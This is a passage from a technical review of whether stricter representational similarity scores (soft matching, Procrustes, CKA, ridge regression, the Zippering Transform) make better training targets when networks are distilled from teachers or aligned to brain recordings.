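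A nonlinear projector can make up for much larger differences between student and teacher. With one hidden layer, it can learn to multiply the signs of the two units in the model that lost B, which recovers $v$ and brings the loss to zero on the four pictures. The student itself still lacks a linearly readable B, which may be the factor a researcher wanted it to learn from the teacher.

Miles, Elezi and Deng (2024), in *$V_kD$*, tested this concern in distillation. They argue that an expressive projector may take a shortcut by learning a complicated map between student and teacher, and that the student loses what the projector learned when the projector is discarded. They instead use a projector with perpendicular rows of unit length, which preserves inner products between the student's activity patterns and amounts to rotating them into the teacher's larger space. To keep the projector in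 this form throughout training, they compute the exponential of a matrix $W$ with $W = -W^\top$. This exponential is always a rotation, and they drop its surplus rows to get the projector.

In one experiment, a convolutional network was the teacher for a small image transformer with about 6 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The same architecture reaches 72.2% accuracy without a teacher.

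| Projector and teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither constraint nor normalisation | 76.3% |
| Normalised teacher activity | 76.9% |
| Orthogonal projector | 77.9% |
| Orthogonal projector and normalised teacher activity | 78.3% |

In this experiment, distillation with the permissive target gained 4.1 percentage points, so the unconstrained projector didn't absorb all of the loss. Adding only the orthogonal constraint gained another 1.6 points.

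Miles and colleagues also found that a multilayer projector and an ensemble of projectors did better than a single linear layer in short training runs, but worse in longer ones. The orthogonal projector had the best final accuracy and reached it sooner, in about 200 passes through the data. The researchers attribute the crossover to the more expressive projectors starting to learn representations that the student doesn't share. The pattern fits that account, but they measured the student's accuracy, not its similarity to the teacher after the projector was removed. The orthogonal projector might help partly by making optimisation easier.

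Notaro and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew how much structure was shared. They created twelve artificial groups of data, each with six classes, and set the true agreement between the groups' class arrangements at 0.30. In a network trained on the data, the measured agreement was 0.46. When they first adjusted the groups to have the same variances and covariances, it rose to 0.84, far above the true 0.30. Removing only each group's mean left it at 0.46.

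When all the groups did share one arrangement, the flexible adjustment raised the measured agreement from 0.69 to 0.95, close to the true value of 1. A high value after a flexible adjustment is therefore ambiguous, because the adjustment can uncover shared structure or create the appearance of it. The noise ceiling didn't distinguish the two cases, because it rose along with the agreement. When little structure was shared, the most inflated result had the smallest gap to its ceiling.

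A rigid map is a disadvantage when the teacher's own geometry is a poor target. Miles and colleagues trained image generators on a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images and scored them by Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. The generators scored 35.4 without distillation, 24.9 with the orthogonal projector alone, and 18.0 with an earlier method that adds a loss rewarding diverse images. A rotation preserves the teacher's variances, so a few strong components can dominate what the student learns. Whitening the teacher's activity, which makes its features uncorrelated and equal in variance, removed this imbalance and improved the score with the orthogonal projector to 16.9.

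## Whether a strict training target resists gaming or over-constrains learning

The orthogonal projector over-constrained students in image generation until Miles and colleagues whitened the teacher's activity. Before that, the target penalised students that lacked the teacher's uneven variances, although students did better without copying them.

### A second copy as a test

One way to check for over-constraint is to train the same architecture twice on the same data, starting from different random weights. If the two networks reach the same high performance, they are equally acceptable solutions. One network then serves as the target, and the other is scored against it. Any shortfall from a perfect score is a penalty for differences that don't affect the task.

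Low scores between such copies are a sign that the measure is too strict. A measure can also be too permissive, giving high scores to pairs of representations that serve different functions, such as those of an early and a late layer.

A strict training target doesn't always hurt learning. If the target is another network with the same architecture, the student can match it unit by unit by learning the same weights, and loses only the freedom to reach a different solution. With brain recordings as the target, there may be no setting of the student's weights that both reproduces the recorded neurons' activity and performs the task. A very strict target then takes capacity away from the task.

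The test also depends on what follows the layer. In the four-picture example, soft matching penalizes the rotated model. This penalty over-constrains the model if a linear readout follows, but is justified if a ReLU follows.

### Maps between individuals

Thobani and colleagues formalize a similar idea, with individual animals in place of copies. Their *inter-animal transform class* is the smallest set of functions that maps responses between individuals of a population as accurately as possible. Even the best map may be imperfect, because one individual may respond identically to two stimuli that another distinguishes. On this view, a good model of a brain area should map to and from each individual through the same class of functions.

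Finding this class would require a search over all possible functions, so they compared a handful of known candidates. A good candidate should predict one individual's responses from another's in the same area, and it should predict poorly between different areas. They summarise the balance with the *silhouette score*:

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max(a(i),\, b(i))}$$

Here $i$ is one layer of one network, or one area of one animal. Its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other individuals is $a(i)$, and its average dissimilarity to all other layers is $b(i)$. A large $a$ indicates that the score is too strict, and a small $b$ indicates that it is too permissive.

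The first population was simulated, so every unit could be measured. It consisted of copies of AlexNet trained without labels on small images, each from a different random seed. To make the units more like neurons, the researchers replaced the ReLU with the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, and added noise that grows with the response. Softplus rises smoothly and never reaches zero, much as a neuron with noisy input sometimes fires even when its average input is below threshold. The researchers compared responses to 10,000 photographs, fitting each map on 80% of the photographs and measuring R² in both directions on the rest.

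Because the copies match better under a linear map before the nonlinear function than after it, the researchers designed a map that takes the function into account, the *Zippering Transform*:

1. Undo the softplus for each unit of the source copy, which recovers its summed input.
2. Fit a linear map from these summed inputs to those of the other copy's units.
3. Apply the softplus again to predict the other copy's responses.

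For example, suppose two ReLU units in one copy receive summed inputs of (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (0, 0) for four stimuli. The ReLU leaves these unchanged because none is negative. A ReLU unit in the other copy receives the first input minus the second, which is 2, −2, 0 and 0, so it outputs 2, 0, 0 and 0. The best single unit in the first copy predicts this output with an R² of 1/3, and the best weighted sum of both units plus a constant reaches 2/3. The three-step map predicts it exactly. If the first copy's inputs included negative values, the ReLU would discard information that step 1 needs. Softplus avoids this problem because it is invertible.

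In the simulated population, the Zippering Transform predicted responses in the same layer across copies substantially better than ridge regression did, while soft matching did worse than regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns to translate between copies did not do substantially better than the Zippering Transform, so the transform's predictions are probably close to the best achievable.

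Soft matching was also worse at telling layers apart. Its scores between copies of the same layer were so low that scores between different layers could not be much lower, and it rated neighbouring layers 2 and 3 as dissimilar even compared with layers 2 and 4. The seven-layer network had the opposite problem because it was flexible enough to predict across layers too. It still had a slightly better silhouette score than ridge regression because it was more accurate within a layer, but both it and RSA had lower silhouette scores than the Zippering Transform.

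The Zippering Transform allows any reordering of the units, as linear regression does, but it also allows nonlinear maps that regression excludes, and it excludes most linear maps of the outputs. It is therefore not a compromise between unit matching and regression, and the best class of functions need not fall on a scale from strict to permissive. When the target is another network, a researcher could get much of the benefit by using a linear map to compare the units' summed inputs. Neurons' summed inputs are hard to measure, so for brains Thobani and colleagues use an approximate version of the transform, which makes the source responses closer to normally distributed and assumes an exponential function for the target.

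The mouse data came from 31 animals and six brain areas, with responses to 118 stimuli averaged over 50 trials. The methods ranked in the same order when predicting a held-out mouse from the pooled others, with soft matching worst, ridge regression substantially better, and the approximate Zippering Transform better still. Soft matching was also the worse of the two at separating areas. Overfitting is unlikely to explain soft matching's poor results, because with so few stimuli it should hurt the flexible maps most. Incomplete recording is a more plausible explanation, because a neuron's counterpart in another mouse may not have been recorded. But it can't explain the simulated result, which used every unit at the centre of the visual field in each layer.

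The human data were functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of seven visual areas, made while people viewed 1,000 natural images. Ridge regression was best at predicting one person's responses from another's and at telling the areas apart. The Zippering Transform came close but did not improve on it, perhaps because averaging over many neurons in each voxel hides the nonlinear function. Regressions restricted to few predictors, which lie between ridge regression and soft matching in strictness, did worse at both.

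Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction does not really conflict with telling mechanisms apart. They acknowledge that their simulated population varied only in random seed and data order, which may not resemble how brains vary. They also think their best estimate is still too loose, because individuals partly share the axes of single units. They suggest a hybrid that accounts for the nonlinear function but lets units mix only within limited groups.

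### Predicting in both directions

Ridge regression may provide much of the benefit of a stricter method if it is run in both directions. An earlier comparison of networks with visual cortex included a *topographic* network, whose units are arranged in space so that neighbours respond alike. One-to-one matching could distinguish it from non-topographic networks, but ridge regression from network to brain couldn't. When Thobani and colleagues also predicted the network's units from the brain, ridge regression favoured the topographic network by a wider margin than soft matching did. With four candidate models of mouse cortex, soft matching separated the models more strongly than ridge regression from network to brain, but less strongly from brain to network. Averaged over both directions, the two methods separated the models about equally.

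The earlier dimension counts show why it matters whether the target must also predict the model. With 100 target units and 1,001 stimuli, a 900-unit model that predicts the target perfectly still has 890,000 free dimensions. If the target must also predict the model perfectly, every model unit has to be a weighted sum of the 100 target units, which leaves only 100 × 900 = 90,000 dimensions. Requiring a Procrustes distance of zero leaves 84,950. Most of a wide network's freedom therefore comes from units that the target doesn't have to predict, rather than from remixing units.

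A two-way linear target would therefore be much harder to game than a one-way target, while still accepting any invertible linear remixing. But it would also over-constrain learning by penalizing the network for every feature missing from the recorded neurons, even if the task requires that feature and unrecorded neurons carry it.

### Where stricter scores separate better

Wu and colleagues report nearly the opposite ranking of scores. They compared 35 vision networks, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and asked how well each score separated families of networks. A family combines an architecture with a training method, such as convolutional networks trained with labels or transformers trained without them. Their main measure was

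$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}})}}$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores for pairs within a family and pairs from different families. Linear predictivity had a d′ of 2.09, Procrustes alignment 2.96 and soft matching 3.59, so separation improved as the allowed map became stricter. The two forms of canonical correlation analysis did worst, at 1.55 and 1.02.

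This order fails for scores that don't fit a map. Linear CKA reached 3.91 and RSA 3.95, although CKA ignores rotations and so is more permissive than the distance form of soft matching, up to overall scale. CKA also separated the families much better than the angular Procrustes distance, even though both count the same pairs as perfect matches. Invariance therefore explains only part of the ranking. The RSA result is ambiguous because Wu and colleagues describe their version as unaffected by rotation but used correlation distance, which isn't rotation-invariant.

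The two studies differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement:

| | Thobani and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that should score high | Same layer, different random seed | Same family |
| Networks that should score low | Different layers | Different families |
| Linear map | Ridge regression | Ordinary least squares |
| Fit of the map | R² | Average correlation |
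| Main measure of separation | Silhouette score | d′ |

The most important difference between comparing network families and training on a similarity score is what the score should detect. In a comparison, a score succeeds if it gives networks from different families low similarity. But if networks from both families are good solutions and one of them is the training target, the same low similarity over-constrains learning by penalizing the other.

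The measures of separation also differ in whether they reward high similarity within a group. Suppose a strict score averages 0.3 within groups and 0.1 between them, and a permissive score averages 0.9 and 0.7. With equal spreads, d′ is the same for both. The silhouette score, calculated from one minus each average, rewards high within-group similarity, so it is about 0.22 for the strict score and 0.67 for the permissive one. The level also matters in training, because a loss of $1 - s$ penalizes any score below 1, even if two equally good networks would reach only 0.3. Wu and colleagues also calculated silhouette scores, and soft matching still scored higher than linear predictivity (0.30 against 0.14), so the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation.

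The method of fitting probably matters most for the brain data. Both studies used responses to 1,000 images from the same public fMRI dataset and asked whether the same area looked alike across people. Thobani and colleagues found ridge regression best, whereas Wu and colleagues again found that scores based on geometry or unit tuning separated areas better than linear predictivity did. Wu and colleagues' regression had no penalty on large weights and was fitted on about 800 images at a time. In ordinary least squares with n images and p normally distributed predictors, estimation error adds about p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance to the test error. With 400 voxels, that doubles the error that would remain with perfect weights. With 700 voxels, it adds seven times the noise variance. Ridge regression limits this error by shrinking the weights. Linear predictivity may therefore have looked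 worse than it needed to, by amounts that varied with the size of the area. Refitting the maps with a ridge penalty would test this.

### Which differences show up in behaviour

If a network is meant to behave like its target, a score should penalise differences that affect behaviour and tolerate the rest. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* tested how well scores do this, using 19 vision networks and 20 image datasets. Some datasets kept the original labels but altered the images, for example into silhouettes, and others introduced new tasks, such as recognising flowers. The researchers trained a linear readout on each network, compared the networks' answers and mistakes, and correlated these behavioural similarities with the similarities given by each representational score.

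Procrustes distance had the highest average correlation with behaviour, at 0.70, followed by linear CKA at 0.66, RSA at 0.53, linear predictivity at 0.30 and canonical correlation analysis at 0.22. Soft matching was the best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61, while no behavioural measure separated them by more than 0.61 on average. Training a convolutional network to match a transformer unit by unit would therefore penalise it for a difference that had little effect on behaviour in these tests.

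The linear readout used in these results favors geometry because it can undo a rotation. The researchers note that a sparse readout, which uses only a few units, could make unit-level structure matter more.

The objection by Yamins and Nayebi to including untrained networks concerns the correlations with behaviour. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 4 of the 19 networks were untrained, which fits the description of randomised versions of four architectures. Then 60 of the 171 pairs would consist of one trained and one untrained network. Suppose also that a score and behaviour agreed only on which pairs were mixed in this way, and on nothing else. If a fraction $q$ of the pairs is mixed and the spreads are equal, the correlation between a measure and the mixed or unmixed label is

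$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)\,d'^2}{1 + q(1-q)\,d'^2}}$$

Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of 3.73, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.87 between the distance and whether a network was trained. The weakest behavioural measure had a d′ of 1.68, or a correlation of 0.63. Multiplying the two gives about 0.55, the correlation between Procrustes distance and behaviour that the difference between trained and untrained networks would produce on its own. For linear predictivity, whose d′ was 0.55, the same calculation gives 0.16.

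The untrained networks could therefore account for most of the gap between the two scores, although the calculation doesn't show that they do, because it assumes no agreement among trained networks. Still, the reported correlations are weak evidence about which score would better distinguish two competent networks. That is the relevant comparison for a training target, since a network that is also trained on a task seldom ends up near an untrained one.

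### Problems that strictness doesn't solve

A stricter score allows fewer transformations, but this doesn't determine how heavily it penalises each kind of error. The inner-product form of soft matching weights units by their variance. The correlation form weights them all equally, so noisy neurons have as much influence as reliable ones. If 40 of 100 recorded neurons carry mostly noise, two fifths of the correlation score depends on them, and a network can raise its score on the training stimuli by memorising the noise. Weighting each neuron by how consistently it responds to repeated stimuli would reduce the problem, though the researcher must then decide how much a weak but reliable signal should count.

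Yamins and Nayebi point out that if electrodes sample some kinds of neuron more than others, the distance table changes much as it would if units were duplicated. A network trained on CKA or Procrustes distance would then have to reproduce the sampling bias along with the representation. Linear predictivity is less affected by this bias.

Making the score stricter does even less to constrain the probe set, because a researcher chooses the stimuli before calculating any score. The vowel study by Khaous and Wisniewski shows how much this choice matters. It compared 27 representations, including those of untrained networks, with a reference layout of the vowels. This layout places each vowel in a plane according to the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, so it doesn't depend on any model.

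Researchers drew 500 random subsets of the 28 English vowel categories at each of several sizes and calculated how much better a trained speech model matched the layout than spectral features did. With subsets of five categories, two analysts who chose different subsets would report gaps between the model and the spectral features that differed, on average, by more than two and a half times the gap itself.

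| Number of categories | Average gap | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

Individual results become much more reliable with more categories, partly because the samples overlap more. Any two sets of 20 drawn from 28, for example, share at least 12 categories. Unrealistic subsets explain little of the variation, since restricting the draws to subsets about as spread out as the vowel systems of real languages reduced the standard deviation at five categories by only 22%.

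Among 16 trained and spectral representations in English, the rankings from RSA and Procrustes had a correlation of 0.64. Rankings from two random subsets of 14 categories had a correlation of 0.84, so the choice of score affected the rankings more than the choice of categories did. With five categories, the correlation between subsets fell to 0.31, and the choice of categories mattered more. The study didn't include a unit-matching score, and none of the models was trained on the vowel layout.

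Khaous and Wisniewski also merged the 28 English vowels into 12, which raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over its untrained versions shrank from 0.32 to 0.22. As a training target, the coarser table would be easier to match, and it would not require a network to tell the merged vowels apart.

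Even a perfect one-to-one match between units fixes only four independent numbers per unit when there are five vowel categories and responses are centred, so it doesn't constrain the response to a sixth vowel. Adding stimuli that cover the distinctions that matter would constrain the network in ways that no stricter score on the same five categories can.

### Training on strict targets

The studies by Thobani, Wu and their colleagues, and the behavioural comparison, all scored networks that had not been trained on the scores. A score that separates such networks well could still be easy to raise by gradient descent. CKA is the clearest example. It separated families of networks almost as well as any other score, yet Davari and colleagues could change it at will with little effect on accuracy.

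Srivastava and colleagues trained networks with soft matching in the loss, some to match a reference network's axes and others to avoid them. Because both groups trained on the same score, comparing them doesn't show whether a stricter score helps. A test of over-constraint would train three groups of otherwise identical networks to align with the same reference, one group each using soft matching, CKA and linear predictivity, and a fourth group on the task alone. The alignment weight λ would need tuning separately for each score, since the same λ produces a much larger loss when good networks typically score 0.3 than when they score 0.9.

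The reference should also come from a different architecture or a brain. If it shares the student's architecture, some setting of the student's weights is guaranteed to satisfy both the task and the strictest score, which would hide the over-constraint most likely to occur in practice.

Miles and colleagues provide the closest comparison of a strict and a permissive target in training. The orthogonal projector's advantage in image classification suggests that requiring the student to match the teacher up to a rotation needn't hurt when the teacher's geometry is useful. It doesn't show whether matching individual units would help or hurt.

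### Setting the level by how much individuals differ

One alternative to choosing a strict or a permissive score is to choose how high a score to demand. The test proposed by Feather and colleagues does this for finished models:

1. Choose a score and calculate the distance between every pair of animals.
2. Calculate the distance from the model to each animal.
3. Compare the two sets of distances with a statistical test that doesn't assume a particular distribution.
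4. Accept the model if the test detects no difference and the model's distances aren't systematically larger.

A strict score is less of a problem under this rule, because the animals also score poorly against each other, which lowers the score a model needs to reach. The rule also shows when models have little room left to improve on a benchmark. In the figures Feather and colleagues collect, models of macaque IT cortex and mouse visual cortex already reach about 90% of the agreement between animals, while models of a frontal area remain far below that.

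The weakness is that there are only three animals, which give three distances between animals and three from the model. Even if all of the model's distances are larger than those between animals, the smallest two-sided p-value from a rank test is 2/20 = 0.10. The test can therefore never detect a difference at the usual 5% level, and the conclusion depends on comparing the averages. The p-value would be unreliable even with more animals, because distances that share an animal aren't independent.

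The same idea could limit a training loss. If $c$ is the average score between individuals, the similarity term could be

$$\lambda \max\bigl(0,\; c - s(X, Y)\bigr)$$

which stops pushing once the network is as close to the target as another individual would be. Neither Thobani and colleagues nor Feather and colleagues train networks this way, and the limit would have costs. Under CKA, training recovers weak components last, so stopping at 0.9 could leave them out. Under soft matching, a limit of 0.3 would remove most of the over-constraint, but a network could reach it by matching a minority of units well and ignoring the others. A lower bar leaves more ways to get over it.

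### Combining scores

Wu and colleagues combined their scores with *similarity network fusion*, a method from genetics. Each score defines a graph whose points are the networks, with strong links between similar ones. The method repeatedly updates each graph using each network's links to its nearest neighbours and the average of the other graphs, then averages the results. Links that are strong in several graphs grow stronger, and weak links found in only one graph fade. The fused similarity separated the families with a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of the best single score. Averaging the scores directly did not produce this gain. Some of the gain may come from the repeated updating, which draws neighbours together and so shrinks the spread in the denominator of d′.

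Fusion is a tool for sorting a collection of networks and would be awkward to use as a loss. The fused similarity of two networks depends on all the others in the collection, so adding or removing a network changes the target. The nearest neighbours also change in jumps during training. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the individual scores for interpretation.

A weighted sum of scores is simpler to train on, but it matters which scores go into it. For the model that lost B, CKA is 0.988, so a loss based on CKA alone is almost zero. Adding linear predictivity, averaged over units, raises the loss by 0.50, but training on the sum still wouldn't restore B because neither score's gradient does so from this point. Adding NBS or the correlation form of soft matching would work better, because both push the second unit towards $v$ even when that unit contains none of $v$. Of the two, only NBS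 accepts any rotation, so it would restore B without requiring the units to match.

### Checking with a score that was not trained on

The easiest safeguard is to keep one score out of training and use it as a check. The check is informative only if a high training score doesn't already guarantee a high result on it. For example, the inner-product form of soft matching can't exceed NBS, so it is a useful check on a network trained on NBS, but a network trained to score high on that form of soft matching will score high on NBS automatically. For a network trained on CKA, linear predictivity averaged over units would reveal weak components that the network has lost, and predicting the network from the target would reveal features that the target lacks.

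Behaviour is a useful check because behavioural measures agree with each other more closely than representational scores do, so a conclusion about behaviour depends less on which measure a researcher picks. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* reports an average correlation of 0.85 between behavioural measures and 0.58 between representational scores. The untrained networks may have raised both figures, as they could have raised the correlations between scores and behaviour.

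The check should also use new stimuli and new individuals, as Dapello and colleagues did when they tested their networks on held-out animals. Switching to a different similarity score can't reveal that a network has fitted the noise in one animal's recordings, because every score calculated from those recordings contains the same noise.

A held-out check is no longer independent if researchers use it to choose among many training runs. If 50 runs differ only by chance on the held-out score, the best will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and reporting that run would make the training method look better than it is. Choosing runs this way makes the check a second training target, so the final evaluation needs a score, a set of stimuli or an animal that played no part in the selection.
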